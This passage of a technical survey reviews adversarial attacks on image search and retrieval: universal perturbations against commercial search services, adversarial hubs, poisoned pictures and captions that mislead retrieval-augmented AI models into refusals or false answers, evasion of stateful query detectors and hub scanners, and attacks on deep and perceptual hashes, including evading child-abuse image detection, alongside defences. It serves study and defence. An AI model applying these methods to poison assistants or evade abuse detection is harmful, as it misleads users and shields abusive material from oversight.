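Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, tested four large image search services without using any searches to build the attack. They computed a universal perturbation on a public CLIP model and chose its target with a word, "hen". Their loss compares two directions in CLIP's shared space:

- the change in a picture's embedding when the pattern is added
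- the difference between the embedding of "hen" and that of the picture's original label

Training aligns the two and steers the picture away from other labels. Using differences cancels out features that the training pictures happen to share, such as a blue tint. Xu and colleagues also randomly rotate, shift, resize and partly cover the pictures during training, so that the pattern doesn't depend on exact pixel positions. Without these transformations, the pattern's success rate against four ImageNet classifiers fell by 57 to 75 percentage points.

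For the search test, they added the pattern to 100 ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 16/255, and submitted each by hand. A photograph that Google had matched to monkeys now returned Wyandottes, a breed of chicken. The next table compares the pattern with the best result from four earlier transfer attacks.

| Service | Xu and colleagues | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 53% | 12% |
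| Baidu | 84% | 23% |
| Taobao | 68% | 16% |
| JD.com | 79% | 21% |

Success here includes objects that resemble hens and things from a similar domain. Counting only actual hens, the rate was still above 40 per cent on all four services. The earlier attacks mostly failed with the same budget, which is good evidence that the pattern did more than degrade the pictures. Each figure is based on 100 pictures, so its margin of error is up to about ten percentage points. The search test covered only one target.

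These figures aren't comparable with the 98 per cent for Bing, because *QAIR* needed only different results, whereas Xu and colleagues needed results of a chosen kind. An earlier attempt to make an image of a flower return the results for a particular tower had failed on an unfamiliar network. Xu and colleagues succeeded, but their target was easier to reach, because an image of any hen would count.

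The pattern can also serve as the starting point for a query attack. In a test on an ImageNet classifier, this reduced the average number of queries from 10,522 to 2,350. Other recent work has reduced the number further. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) limited its attack on CLIP, used as a classifier, to 50 queries, and also tested commercial labelling services from Google, Tencent, Baidu and Imagga. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) uses the edges in a picture of the target category to speed up the early stage of the attack.

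Both methods need only the label a classifier outputs. To use them on a search service, an attacker would have to turn the list of results into a decision, such as whether any original result remains. Decision-based methods needed thousands of searches in the QAIR comparison, and that figure is therefore out of date as an estimate of how many such an attack requires, though it is uncertain how much of the improvement would carry over to search.

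### Search limits and near-identical queries

A daily limit slows the extraction of a surrogate much more than the attack. At JD.com's limit of 500 searches a day, collecting 1,111 lists takes three days. At 20 a day, it takes 56 days, while an attack with 35 searches takes two. The attacker can shorten either wait by opening more accounts. He can also skip extraction and download an ImageNet network, although the attack did a few percentage points worse that way in the laboratory tests.

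A more useful weakness of the attack is that it searches with nearly the same picture over and over. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of queries and looking for such sequences. Its detector turns each query into an embedding and measures the distance to the most similar earlier ones. The later *Blacklight* (2020) also looks for similar queries, but it rounds the pixel values so that tiny changes tend to disappear, then compares short fingerprints of the results. This takes little enough computation to use on a large stream of queries.

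Chen and colleagues' detector kept a separate history for each account, so an attacker could evade it by spreading queries over several accounts. Blacklight searches one shared history and rejects suspicious queries instead of banning accounts. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), defences of this kind have reduced the success rate of leading attacks on classifiers to as low as 0 per cent. QAIR's trial searches are all slightly altered versions of one picture, so they seem easy for such a detector to catch. The 1,111 searches for the surrogate use different gallery pictures and would be harder to detect.

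Attackers can adapt to stateful defenses, and *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) concluded that these defenses remain vulnerable. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) explains that an attacker can adjust the direction and size of each step so that each query differs just enough from the last to avoid detection. Larger steps have drawbacks, however. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia et al., 2025) found that when black-box attacks have to survive compression, avoid automatic detection and escape human notice, they tend to do better on one of these by doing worse on others.

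False alarms are probably a bigger problem for search than for the classifiers in these studies. A shopper may crop the same photograph three times to get better results, and thousands of people may search with the same product picture or news photograph on the same day. If a detector wrongly rejected one search in 10,000, a service with 25 billion searches a month would turn away 2.5 million. An operator could reduce false alarms by acting only on long runs of slightly different copies, but could then miss an attack that needs only 18 searches.

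Neither measure is very effective against the pattern from Xu and colleagues. The attacker computes it on his own computer and submits each altered photograph once, so he stays within any reasonable limit and sends no series of near-identical queries that could be detected.

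## Planting one image that many searches return

A seller can make one altered picture appear in thousands of unrelated searches, even though Zhou and colleagues' pictures ranked worse as the team added queries. This is possible because some places in an embedding space lie close to almost everything users search for.

### Natural hubs

Some pictures occupy such places without any attack. A hub is an item that appears among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. *GICDM* (2026), a paper on evaluating image generators, measures this with the k-occurrence. Applied to a search system, it is

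O_k(g) = the number of queries that have item g in their top k

When 25,000 queries each return the single nearest of 5,000 pictures (k = 1), each picture is returned five times on average. As the number of dimensions grows, the average stays the same but the counts become more uneven. A few pictures, called hubs, are returned very often, and many others, called antihubs, are never returned.

One image can be the nearest match for many searches because distances between points in high dimensions can be nearly equal. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) gives an example with 10,000 distances between random points. In 300 dimensions, most of the distances were around 25 and none was below 20. When all candidates are almost equally far away, a small advantage decides which is nearest, and a point slightly closer to the mean of the data has that advantage for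 many queries. *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification* (2018) calls this bias spatial centrality.

*GICDM* notes that high dimensionality alone doesn't produce hubs. If embeddings were spread evenly over a sphere, no point would be more central than any other. Real embeddings bunch together. An even spread would give an average cosine of about zero, but Zhang and colleagues measured 0.219 between captions in ImageBind, an encoder that places text, images, sound and three other kinds of input in one space.

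Natural hubs are mostly a nuisance. *scikit-hubness* (2019) mentions odd music recommendations as one effect, and *Balance Act* (2023) found hubs in searches between text and video or images with every method and data set it examined. However, *Down with the Hierarchy* (2024) found that hubs speed up approximate search in graph indexes, where the search moves from neighbour to neighbour towards the query. Deleting every hub might therefore slow the search as well as remove legitimate pictures.

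### Aiming at the average query

Zhang and colleagues showed how to turn any picture into an adversarial hub. The attacker collects about 100 sample queries, scales their embeddings to length one and averages them:

c = (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) / n

He then takes a picture x, such as an advertisement, and uses PGD to find the perturbation r that solves

maximise cos(f(x + r), c), subject to ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε

Averaging the queries gives PGD a single target, however many there are. It also requires no information about the rest of the gallery, whereas Zhou and colleagues' loss needs the embeddings of competing items.

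The best target is c, the average of the sample query embeddings. For any embedding v of length one, the mean cosine with the sample queries is v · c, which is highest when v points in the same direction as c.

A hub must also attract queries that the attacker hasn't seen. Suppose that every two queries have the same cosine, ρ. The average of n queries then has this cosine with a new one:

ρ / √( (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n )

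With ImageBind's ρ of 0.219, the estimate is 0.219 for one sample query, 0.402 for ten and 0.460 for 100. It cannot exceed √ρ, or 0.468, so 100 queries achieve almost all of the possible gain. The measurements fit the estimate well. In ImageBind, the mean cosine between all the captions and their centre was 0.454, and using more than 100 sample queries barely improved the hub.

The target has to be the average itself. When Zhang and colleagues instead aimed at the most central of the sample queries, the hub ranked first in 11.8 per cent of searches, down from 85.1 per cent.

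### Why captions are easier to capture than photographs

The main test used 5,000 pictures from COCO as the gallery and their 25,000 captions as queries. With ImageBind and a budget of 16/255, one hub made from 100 random captions ranked first for 21,136 of the 25,000 queries, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub.

The hub succeeded because pictures and texts lie far apart in ImageBind's space. A random picture has an average cosine of 0.014 with the captions, and a picture and its correct caption average 0.311. The altered picture averaged 0.392 with all the captions, so it was typically closer to a query than the right answer was. It was still about 30° from the average query, the angle whose cosine is 0.392/0.454.

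The next table gives the results averaged over 100 hubs for each of four encoders. OpenCLIP is an open implementation of CLIP, tested here with a transformer (ViT) and a convolutional network (RN50). AudioCLIP adds sound to CLIP.

| Encoder | Correct picture first, before | Correct picture first, after | Hub first | Hub in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 48.4% | 10.9% | 85.1% | 99.0% |
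| OpenCLIP-ViT | 48.5% | 11.3% | 84.4% | 98.9% |
| OpenCLIP-RN50 | 28.3% | 1.4% | 97.6% | 99.7% |
| AudioCLIP | 18.8% | 8.8% | 62.0% | 87.5% |

A single hub takes only one place in each list of results. With ImageBind, the share of captions with the correct picture in the top ten fell only from 81.0 to 79.8 per cent, so most users would see the advertisement above an otherwise normal page. An attacker who wants the whole page needs a hub for every place on it. When the perturbation budget was halved to 8/255, the hub still ranked first for 62.8 per cent of captions, and raising the budget to 64/255 brought that share to only 91.5 per cent.

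The attack was much less effective when the queries were photographs. Zhang and colleagues searched a gallery of 200 bird pictures, one per species, using 5,724 other bird photographs as queries. With OpenCLIP-ViT, the hub ranked first for 4.1 per cent of queries, about twice as often as the strongest natural hub, but it was in the top ten for 90.7 per cent.

They suggest that the difference arises because embeddings cluster by type of input. If the query is a caption, a hub with a cosine of 0.39 outranks a matching picture that scores 0.31. The same score may not be enough when the query is a photograph, because random images already average 0.292 with each other in ImageBind and a good match can score far higher. A hub in the middle of the photographs is seldom the closest image to any of them, even though it is fairly close to them all.

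The top-ten figure for photographs is weak evidence of how well the hub would rank in a large shop's gallery. Ten places are 5 per cent of a gallery of 200, so even a randomly ranked picture would make the top ten for one query in 20. In a gallery of a million, many more pictures could be closer to the query than the hub is.

### What an outsider can do

Zhang and colleagues also attacked an image-search application that Pinecone, a vector database company, published as an example. They did not have the version of CLIP that the application uses, so they computed the hubs on OpenCLIP-ViT. With the same bird pictures, the hub ranked first for 7.5 per cent of photographs and was in the top five for 31.7 per cent. This shows that a hub can work on an encoder its maker has never seen, although the application was only a demonstration with a small gallery.

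For the attack to work, the hidden encoder must resemble one the attacker has. In another test on COCO, Zhang and colleagues computed each hub on three of their four encoders and tried it on the fourth. The hub ranked first for about 77 per cent of captions on ImageBind and 76 per cent on OpenCLIP-ViT. Those two share the core of their image network, so the attacker effectively had a close copy of the target. On OpenCLIP-RN50 and AudioCLIP, the hub ranked first for only 0.1 and 0.2 per cent. These tests don't show whether a hub would still work after changes like those Mercari made to SigLIP.

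An attacker without a suitable surrogate could submit altered pictures to the target's encoder and keep the changes that bring the embedding closer to the average query. This requires an interface that returns embeddings or similarity scores. With 100,000 submissions per hub, the method ranked first for 0.7 to 5.0 per cent of captions, depending on the encoder.

A hub's success also depends on the sample queries used to make it. Hubs made from the captions of a video collection ranked first for 35.8 per cent of COCO captions, but those made from descriptions of birds ranked first for only 4.8 per cent. An attacker who knows roughly what people search for can therefore start with public captions.

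### Hubs for one subject

A shoe seller gains little from appearing in searches for soup, and an advertisement that appears in unrelated searches is easy to notice. Zhang and colleagues therefore made hubs for one subject by averaging only the queries about it. They defined a subject either by a word that the captions share or by a cluster of captions with nearby embeddings. A cluster can include both "mountain climbing" and "camping", although they share no words.

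Word-based hubs ranked first for 28.6 per cent of the captions containing their word and for 0.2 per cent of captions in general. Cluster-based hubs ranked first for every caption in their cluster, probably because captions in a cluster have similar embeddings by definition, while a single word can appear in captions about very different scenes.

These tests appear to use the same captions to build a hub and to measure it, which favours the attack. A stricter version built the hubs from other collections and measured them on COCO captions about the same subjects. Cluster-based hubs still ranked first for 91.1 per cent of those captions when built from video captions and 71.6 per cent when built from bird descriptions, so the method also works on new queries.

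Cluster-based hubs are easier to detect than their name suggests, because they also ranked first for 8.6 per cent of the general captions, or about 2,150 of the 25,000. That is 21 times the count for the strongest natural hub, and an operator who counted how often each image ranked first would notice it.

### Correcting scores with typical queries

*Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) proposed a remedy for natural hubs that needs no change to the encoder. The operator keeps a bank of typical queries and notes which gallery items come first for at least one of them. When one of those items leads the list for a new query, the system replaces each item's similarity s with

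exp(βs) / Σᵢ exp(βpᵢ)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the item's similarities to the K bank queries closest to it, and β sets the strength of the correction.

If all K of an item's bank similarities equal p, the corrected score is exp(β(s − p)) / K. The score then depends on how much closer the item is to the new query than to its bank queries. Suppose a hub has a similarity of 0.39 to the new query and 0.45 to its bank queries, while the right picture has 0.31 and 0.25. The differences are −0.06 and +0.06, so with β = 20 the right picture's corrected score is about 11 times the hub's, although its raw similarity is lower.

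Zhang and colleagues used ImageBind and COCO to test this correction on their hubs. Each figure is the share of captions for which that item ranked first.

| Item | Captions tested | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct picture, general hub in gallery | All | 10.9% | 49.7% |
| General hub | All | 85.1% | 0.0% |
| Word-based hub | Those with the word | 28.6% | 22.9% |
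| Cluster-based hub | Those in the cluster | 100.0% | 95.3% |

The correction removes general hubs because they are close to almost all of the bank's queries. A hub for one subject is close to only a few of them, so its p is low and its score stays high. Adding queries about that subject to the bank should help, but the operator doesn't know which subject an attacker will choose, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that a representative bank might need millions or billions of queries.

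A poorly matched bank also harms ordinary searches. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) describes a later method of this kind and reports a much lower R@1 when the bank came from a different data set than the queries.

Another weakness is that the results in the table assume the operator recomputes the bank similarities whenever a picture enters the gallery, which is impractical for a gallery that changes as fast as JD.com's. If the operator recomputes them once a night, a hub uploaded in the morning can appear in results unchecked all day. Zhang and colleagues also tried a variant that runs over 100 times faster. It kept the general hub to 3.3 per cent of first places but left it in the top ten for 45.2 per cent of captions, compared with 12.2 per cent for the full method.

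### Scanning the gallery for hubs

An operator can look for hubs and remove them instead of correcting every search. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source scanner from Cisco and other organisations. The scanner sends 10,000 test queries to the index, half of them random gallery items and half cluster centres, and retrieves the 20 nearest items for each. An item scores more for ranking high or being close to the query than for ranking near the bottom.

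The scanner then measures how unusual each item's score is. It uses medians because a strong hub raises both the mean and the standard deviation, which would make the hub look less unusual. Suppose six items appear in 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 85 per cent of the lists. The last is only 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, but it is 82 percentage points from the median of 3, while the typical item is 1 point away.

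The scanner also checks whether an item appears in results for many unrelated clusters of queries. On a scale from 0 for a single cluster to 1 for an even spread across clusters, general hubs scored 0.92 and hubs for one topic scored 0.06. The scanner also looks for near-duplicates and for items that keep appearing when it adds noise to the queries.

In galleries of about 5,000 pictures with ten planted hubs, the ten most suspicious items included nine hubs, and the top 20 included all ten. An operator would have to inspect ten ordinary pictures to find every hub. Habler and colleagues also report full detection from the top 0.1 per cent, which can't be right for these galleries because 0.1 per cent is at most six items, too few to include all ten hubs.

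The planted hubs were probably easier to detect than hubs made from actual pictures would be. Habler and colleagues calculated the best embedding directly and put it in the index, without making a picture that produces it. An actual picture has to stay within a perturbation budget, and Zhang and colleagues' hub stopped about 30° short of the centre. That hub ranked first in 85 per cent of searches, so it would still stand out, but a weaker one might not.

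The general scan missed hubs for one topic. In a gallery containing ten of these hubs and 15 harmless items that many queries return, none of the hubs ranked among the ten most suspicious items. When Habler and colleagues limited the test queries to the right topic, the scanner found all ten. An operator has to guess the topic or scan every topic, which adds work. One of the galleries covers 101 kinds of food, and inspecting ten pictures for each would cover about a fifth of the gallery.

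To estimate false alarms at scale, Habler and colleagues ran the scanner on a million web passages with no planted hubs. Every passage scored below 10, while the hubs in their smaller tests had scored between 13 and 17. The gap is encouraging, but the scores come from different collections, and the passages were text, not images. They also didn't test an attacker who knows how the scanner works. Such an attacker could upload several moderate hubs, each scoring low enough to pass.

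### When an AI model answers from the pictures

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an AI model writes an answer from the results of a search. For an attack to succeed, the search must return the planted picture, and the picture must change what the model writes. If the search returns it for 80 per cent of questions and it misleads the model in 70 per cent of those cases, the attack succeeds for 56 per cent of questions. The user may see only the answer, so a picture that would look out of place in a list of results can mislead the model without being noticed.

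Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, attacked assistants that search images of document pages. They altered one page with a combined loss:

L = 2 · L_search + L_answer

Minimising L_search brings the page's embedding closer to those of the target questions, and minimising L_answer makes the attacker's reply more likely. With full knowledge of both models and a budget of 8/255, the researchers tried to make the assistant refuse every question. In a collection of 1,000 pages with CLIP as the encoder, the altered page ranked first for 90 to 98 per cent of new questions, and the answering models gave the refusal almost word for word.

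The page never ranked first against ColPali and GME, two newer encoders built for searching documents. Shereen and colleagues found that CLIP places questions and pages in separate regions, whereas the newer encoders largely mix them. This difference supports Zhang and colleagues' account of why captions are easy to capture, and suggests that general hubs could become harder to make as such encoders spread. The test used only 20 new questions from one collection, although the study also included a second.

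Targeting a single question was easier. The altered page ranked first in two to four out of five attempts on the newer encoders, and in all five on CLIP. None of these attacks worked on models the attacker didn't have.

*Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by changing what the picture shows. To make an assistant give the wrong number of toes for a rooster, the attacker has an image-editing model alter the feet in a real photograph of one. The picture still matches searches about roosters, and a caption written by another model probably won't mention the toes. The attacker needs to know the question, but doesn't need gradients or any knowledge of the assistant's models.

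Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoned-MRAG*, put the false information in text. In the system they target, users ask questions about a picture, such as which building it shows. The attacker copies that picture, adds the question and a false description, and plants five versions of this entry. The search returns only three entries, so these near-perfect matches can fill every place and leave the model with no genuine evidence.

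| Study | What the attacker knows | Planted items | Collection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shereen and colleagues | Both models and sample questions | One page for all questions | 1,000 pages | Page first for 90–98% of questions with CLIP, 0% with newer encoders |
| Liang and colleagues | The question | One picture per question | 30,000 pictures | Attacker's answer for 40–65% |
| Liu and colleagues | The question and its picture | Five picture-text pairs per question | 481,782 pairs | Attacker's answer for 98% on average |

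The 98 per cent figure comes from the largest collection, but it also relies on the most generous assumption, that the attacker knows exactly which photograph a user will submit, which few attackers do. When Liu and colleagues required the planted pictures to match their false descriptions, average success fell to 90 per cent, and the attacker also needed the encoder's parameters and a budget of 32/255.

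Liang and colleagues' figures are the best guide to what an outsider could do to a current assistant, because they include results for models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The figures cover only pictures that passed a check after editing, and about 73 per cent passed at the first attempt. The galleries consisted of everyday photographs from other data sets, apparently without the unedited originals. In a real collection, an edited picture of a rare bird would have to outrank genuine pictures of the same bird.

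In their most worrying result, the edited picture made models switch to the attacker's answer on an average of 62.4 per cent of the questions they could answer correctly on their own. Changes of colour worked best, while changes to the layout or the number of objects misled the models less often.

An attacker who can edit text may not need to alter the image. In *Hidden in the Metadata*, Edemacu and Shokri (2026) planted one false caption per question beside an unchanged image. The false information then appeared in up to 91 per cent of answers on one set of questions and 66 per cent on another. Habler and colleagues cite demonstrations against Microsoft 365 Copilot and Google's Gemini, which also relied on planted documents rather than altered images.

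A forgery detector blocked 3.9 per cent of Liang and colleagues' pictures, and a check of the captions blocked 22.8 per cent. Giving the model two genuine pictures alongside the planted one reduced the share of successful deceptions only from 70.6 to 63.1 per cent. In Shereen and colleagues' tests, a page prepared for an assistant that reads one result had almost no effect on an assistant that read five. When they prepared the page for five results, it worked again with CLIP, though less reliably.

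## Matching images by short codes

Mercari's compressed embeddings have 128 numbers each, and 20 million embeddings take up about 10 gigabytes. A 64-bit code for each picture would reduce that to 160 megabytes. Binary codes are also faster to compare. Instead of the distance between embeddings, a system with binary codes uses the Hamming distance, which is the number of bits that differ between two codes. A processor can count those bits in a few instructions, while a cosine takes 128 multiplications.

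Rounding an embedding to a short code discards small differences, so it removes the effect of some small perturbations. But if the embedding is near a rounding boundary, rounding magnifies them.

### An eight-bit example

A deep hashing model is an encoder whose outputs the system converts to bits, 1 for a positive number and 0 for a negative one. The next table compares a stored picture with a copy that an attacker has altered.

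| Bit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored picture, output | 0.82 | −0.64 | 0.07 | 0.55 | −0.71 | −0.05 | 0.48 | −0.09 |
| Stored picture, code | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Altered copy, output | 0.78 | −0.60 | −0.02 | 0.51 | −0.69 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Altered copy, code | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the system reports a match when two codes differ in at most two bits. The altered copy differs in bits 3, 6 and 8, so the system misses it. No output moved by more than 0.11, and the cosine between the two rows of outputs is still 0.993. A search on the full numbers would therefore treat the pictures as nearly identical. The attack worked because three outputs started close to zero. The first output could have fallen from 0.82 to 0.10 without changing its bit.

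A threshold of three bits would catch this copy, but it would also match more unrelated pictures. Of the 256 possible eight-bit codes, 37 lie within two bits of any given code and 93 lie within three. If unrelated pictures had evenly spread codes, 14 per cent of them would match at a threshold of two bits and 36 per cent at three. Longer codes make chance matches far rarer, though a looser threshold still adds to them.

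A similarity search needs no threshold because it ranks the gallery by Hamming distance. But the distance between two 64-bit codes has only 65 possible values, so many items in a large gallery tie. Product quantisation gives finer distances for the same storage. For example, it could split each of Mercari's embeddings into eight segments and replace each segment with the one-byte index of the closest of 256 typical segments. The eight indices also take up 64 bits, but the distance now combines eight segment distances, which the system looks up in tables. Many systems compress only the gallery and keep the query's embedding exact.

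### Getting a gradient through the rounding

The sign function is flat except for a jump at zero, so PGD can't use its gradient. Attackers therefore replace it with a smooth curve while they compute the perturbation. The system still applies the real sign function when it processes the finished image.

According to *Reliable and Efficient Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Deep Hashing-Based Retrieval* (2023), the first attack on deep hashing was HAG, which only pushed a query away from its own code. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Attack for Deep Hashing based Retrieval*, chose a destination for it as well. They minimise

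L(x) = −(1/K) Σⱼ hⱼ · tanh(α fⱼ(x))

where K is the number of bits, hⱼ is the wanted value of bit j, written as +1 or −1, and fⱼ(x) is the encoder's output before rounding. The tanh curve runs smoothly from −1 to +1, and α sets how steep it is. With α = 1, an output that is 3 away from zero has only about a hundredth of the influence of one that is 0.1 away, so the attack would neglect the bits that are hardest to flip. With α = 0.1, the two count almost equally. Bai and colleagues therefore start with a shallow curve and make it steeper as the calculation goes on.

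An attacker who wants the search to return cats also has to choose a target code. Any single cat picture may be atypical, so Bai and colleagues take the codes of several and choose the majority value for each bit. For the codes 1110, 1011 and 0111, the result is 1111. This differs from each of the three codes by one bit, for a total of three, while any of the three originals would give a total of four. The majority code always has the smallest possible total because each bit adds to the Hamming distance separately.

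In a white-box test in 2020, Bai and colleagues attacked 64-bit codes on ImageNet with a budget of 0.032, or about 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They measured targeted mAP, which counts pictures of the attacker's chosen class as correct. It was 2.0 for unaltered queries and 2.1 with random noise. Aiming at one picture's code raised it to 65.6, and aiming at the voted code raised it to 82.1. Unaltered queries scored 70.1 when searching for their own class, so the voted-code attack retrieved its chosen class more reliably than ordinary search retrieved the correct one. This can happen because an ordinary query may lie at the edge of its class, while the attacker aims for the middle.

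Later attacks also used a class code but obtained it differently. *Prototype-supervised Adversarial Network for Targeted Attack of Deep Hashing* (2021) trains one network to produce the code and a generator to alter the picture. *Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval* (2023) also considers irrelevant pictures, and uses the attack to train more robust models.

*DiffHash* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to describe the target picture and a small network to turn the description into a code. The attack then edits the query inside a diffusion model, an image generator that works on a compressed version of the picture, until the query's code approaches the target code. On NUS-WIDE, a collection of labelled web photographs, this raised the targeted mAP for 32-bit codes from 26.7 to 80.0. The best older attack reached 75.8 while changing each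 pixel by at most 8/255. DiffHash's loss penalises changes to the compressed picture but sets no hard limit for each pixel, so the comparison may not be entirely fair.

The 2025 tests also show that a high score against one hashing model is poor evidence of how well the same attack would work against another. Bai and colleagues had raised the targeted mAP on NUS-WIDE from 36.0 to 85.7 with 32-bit codes. When the DiffHash researchers ran the same method at about the same budget, it raised the mAP only from 26.7 to 36.1. They used a different network and a different way of training the codes, and either could explain the gap.

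### Attacking product quantisation

Choosing the closest typical segment is another jump without a gradient. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Deep Product Quantization Network for Image Retrieval*, replace the choice with probabilities. For a segment z of the query's embedding and the table entries c₁, c₂ and so on, entry k gets the probability

pₖ = exp(z · cₖ) / Σⱼ exp(z · cⱼ)

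These probabilities change smoothly as the picture changes. Feng and colleagues push the whole set of probabilities away from its original pattern, which moves the segment away from all the entries it used to resemble. Lowering only the probability of the entry that the system originally chose would be simpler, but the segment might then move to a very similar entry, and the search results would hardly change.

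They tested this in 2020 on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, giving the attacker a budget of 8/255 and full knowledge of the system. With AlexNet and 16-bit codes, mAP fell from 81.0 to 13.7 when the attack lowered only the chosen entry's probability, and to 12.3 when it disturbed the whole pattern. A random order would score about 10, because each class makes up a tenth of the pictures. An attack that ignored the quantisation and only moved the embedding lowered mAP to 27.5, so compression offered little protection even against an attacker who didn't plan for it.

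The attacker doesn't need to know how long the codes are. Perturbations computed for 16-bit codes cut the mAP of a 36-bit system to 17.0, and those computed for 36-bit codes cut it to 17.2. Differences between networks matter much more. Images altered using a ResNet-18 lowered mAP from 87.1 to 46.0 on a ResNet-50, a larger network of the same family, but only from 83.6 to 64.5 on a VGG16.

### Finding copies of known pictures

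A perceptual hash is a short code for recognising copies of a particular picture. It should stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture, whereas changing a single pixel completely changes the kind of cryptographic hash that protects files. Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ compute perceptual hashes with hand-designed formulas, while deep perceptual hashing uses a neural network. Perceptual hashes are used for copyright matching and for detecting known child sexual abuse material (CSAM), for which child-protection organisations supply lists of hashes.

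An evasion attack makes the system miss a copy. The people in the picture bear most of the harm, because the picture keeps circulating. When Apple announced a plan in 2021 to detect child sexual abuse images, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection called it a win for survivors whose images had been shared repeatedly for years.

In a forced collision, someone alters an innocent picture so that its hash matches one on the list. Anyone who has the picture may then lose an account or come under investigation. Many such pictures at once could also overwhelm the people who review matches. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) describes a political version, in which a government spreads altered pictures that appeal to its critics and uses the matches to identify who has saved them.

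Evasion is the easier of the two. In the eight-bit example, 219 of the 256 codes are misses and only 37 are matches. An operator can make evasion harder by loosening the threshold, but the number of added false matches grows with the number of pictures. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021) found that an attacker could alter nearly any image to evade the perceptual hashes it tested while keeping the image's content. It estimated that a threshold loose enough to make this harder would probably flag more than a billion images a day by mistake.

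### The dispute over NeuralHash

Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) describes a plan to move the matching from Apple's servers to its users' devices. Before a photograph went to iCloud Photos, the phone would compute its hash with a system called NeuralHash and compare it with an unreadable list of hashes stored on the device. Cryptography would hide the result from the user, and the phone would upload it in an encrypted voucher along with the photograph. Apple could open the vouchers only after an account had passed a set number of matches. A person at Apple would then check the pictures before closing the account and reporting it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports.

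NeuralHash resembles the eight-bit example. As Struppek and colleagues explain, a neural network turns the picture into 128 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point. The system then records which side of each of 96 fixed planes the point lies on, giving a 96-bit code.

Security researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, feared that governments could use Apple's proposal for mass surveillance, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021). Apple replied that it expected to require 30 matching pictures before any review, and put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion a year.

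That estimate covers only accidental errors, but an attacker can create matches deliberately. Struppek and colleagues tested NeuralHash on ordinary photographs, using a list of hashes made from pictures of dogs. Slight alterations changed the hash of almost every photograph, as did some basic edits, but moderate compression had little effect. The researchers could also alter most photographs to match an entry on the list, though this sometimes left visible patches of colour. The hashes also revealed some information about the pictures. Given only the hash, a classifier chose the correct category out of 1,000 in 4.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent by chance.

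On-device matching makes such attacks easier because an outsider can extract the network from the device and compute gradients. Struppek and colleagues concluded that deep perceptual hashing was not ready for this use. Their evidence is stronger for evasion than for framing innocent people, because they attacked only the hash and not the safeguards around it. The blog Educated Guesswork describes three safeguards: the list of hashes was secret, a second, different hash had to confirm each match, and a person looked at the result. Someone trying to frame a user would also have needed to get 30 falsely matching pictures into the victim's account. Secrecy is the weakest of these protections against a government, which may have access to the list.

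The surveillance objection applies even if nobody can fool the hash, because a perfectly reliable hash would find banned political pictures just as well if someone added them to the list. 9to5Mac quotes Apple's answer that such additions would have no effect unless someone also coerced the company's human reviewers. But critics worried that a government might do exactly that, and users could not inspect the list.

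Apple dropped the plan in December 2022, according to MacRumors' *Apple Abandons Controversial Plans to Detect Known CSAM in iCloud Photos* (2022). According to TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo Scanning* (2023), Apple's director of user privacy and child safety wrote in 2023 that the company couldn't have carried out the plan without endangering users' security and privacy. A later version of Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* describes a different feature, which warns children about nudity and sends no information off the device.

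### Strengthening a hash without retraining it

A service that has already computed billions of codes would have to recompute them if it replaced its hash. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) proposes DualShield, a defence that keeps the existing hash but changes the stored picture and how the system compares it.

**Publication-time hardening** adds a perturbation of up to 16/255 to a picture before it goes online, computed to keep slightly altered copies well inside the matching threshold. In the eight-bit example, it would move the outputs for bits 3, 6 and 8 away from zero. Anyone who later copies the picture gets the hardened version.

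When someone uploads a picture, **matching-time smoothing** adds random noise to both the upload and the stored picture, compares their hashes, repeats this thousands of times, and uses the majority result. An altered copy just outside the matching threshold may fall back inside it in most of the noisy comparisons.

Sun and colleagues tested eight hashes, including NeuralHash, each on 300 pairs of pictures. The white-box attacker knew the hash and the defence, while the black-box attacker saw only how many bits differed. The next table gives the share of attacks that evaded a match, averaged over the hashes and three attack strengths.

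| Version | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|
| Original hash | 98.6% | 20.6% |
| With smoothing | 43.8% | 18.0% |
| With smoothing and hardening | 11.8% | 1.3% |

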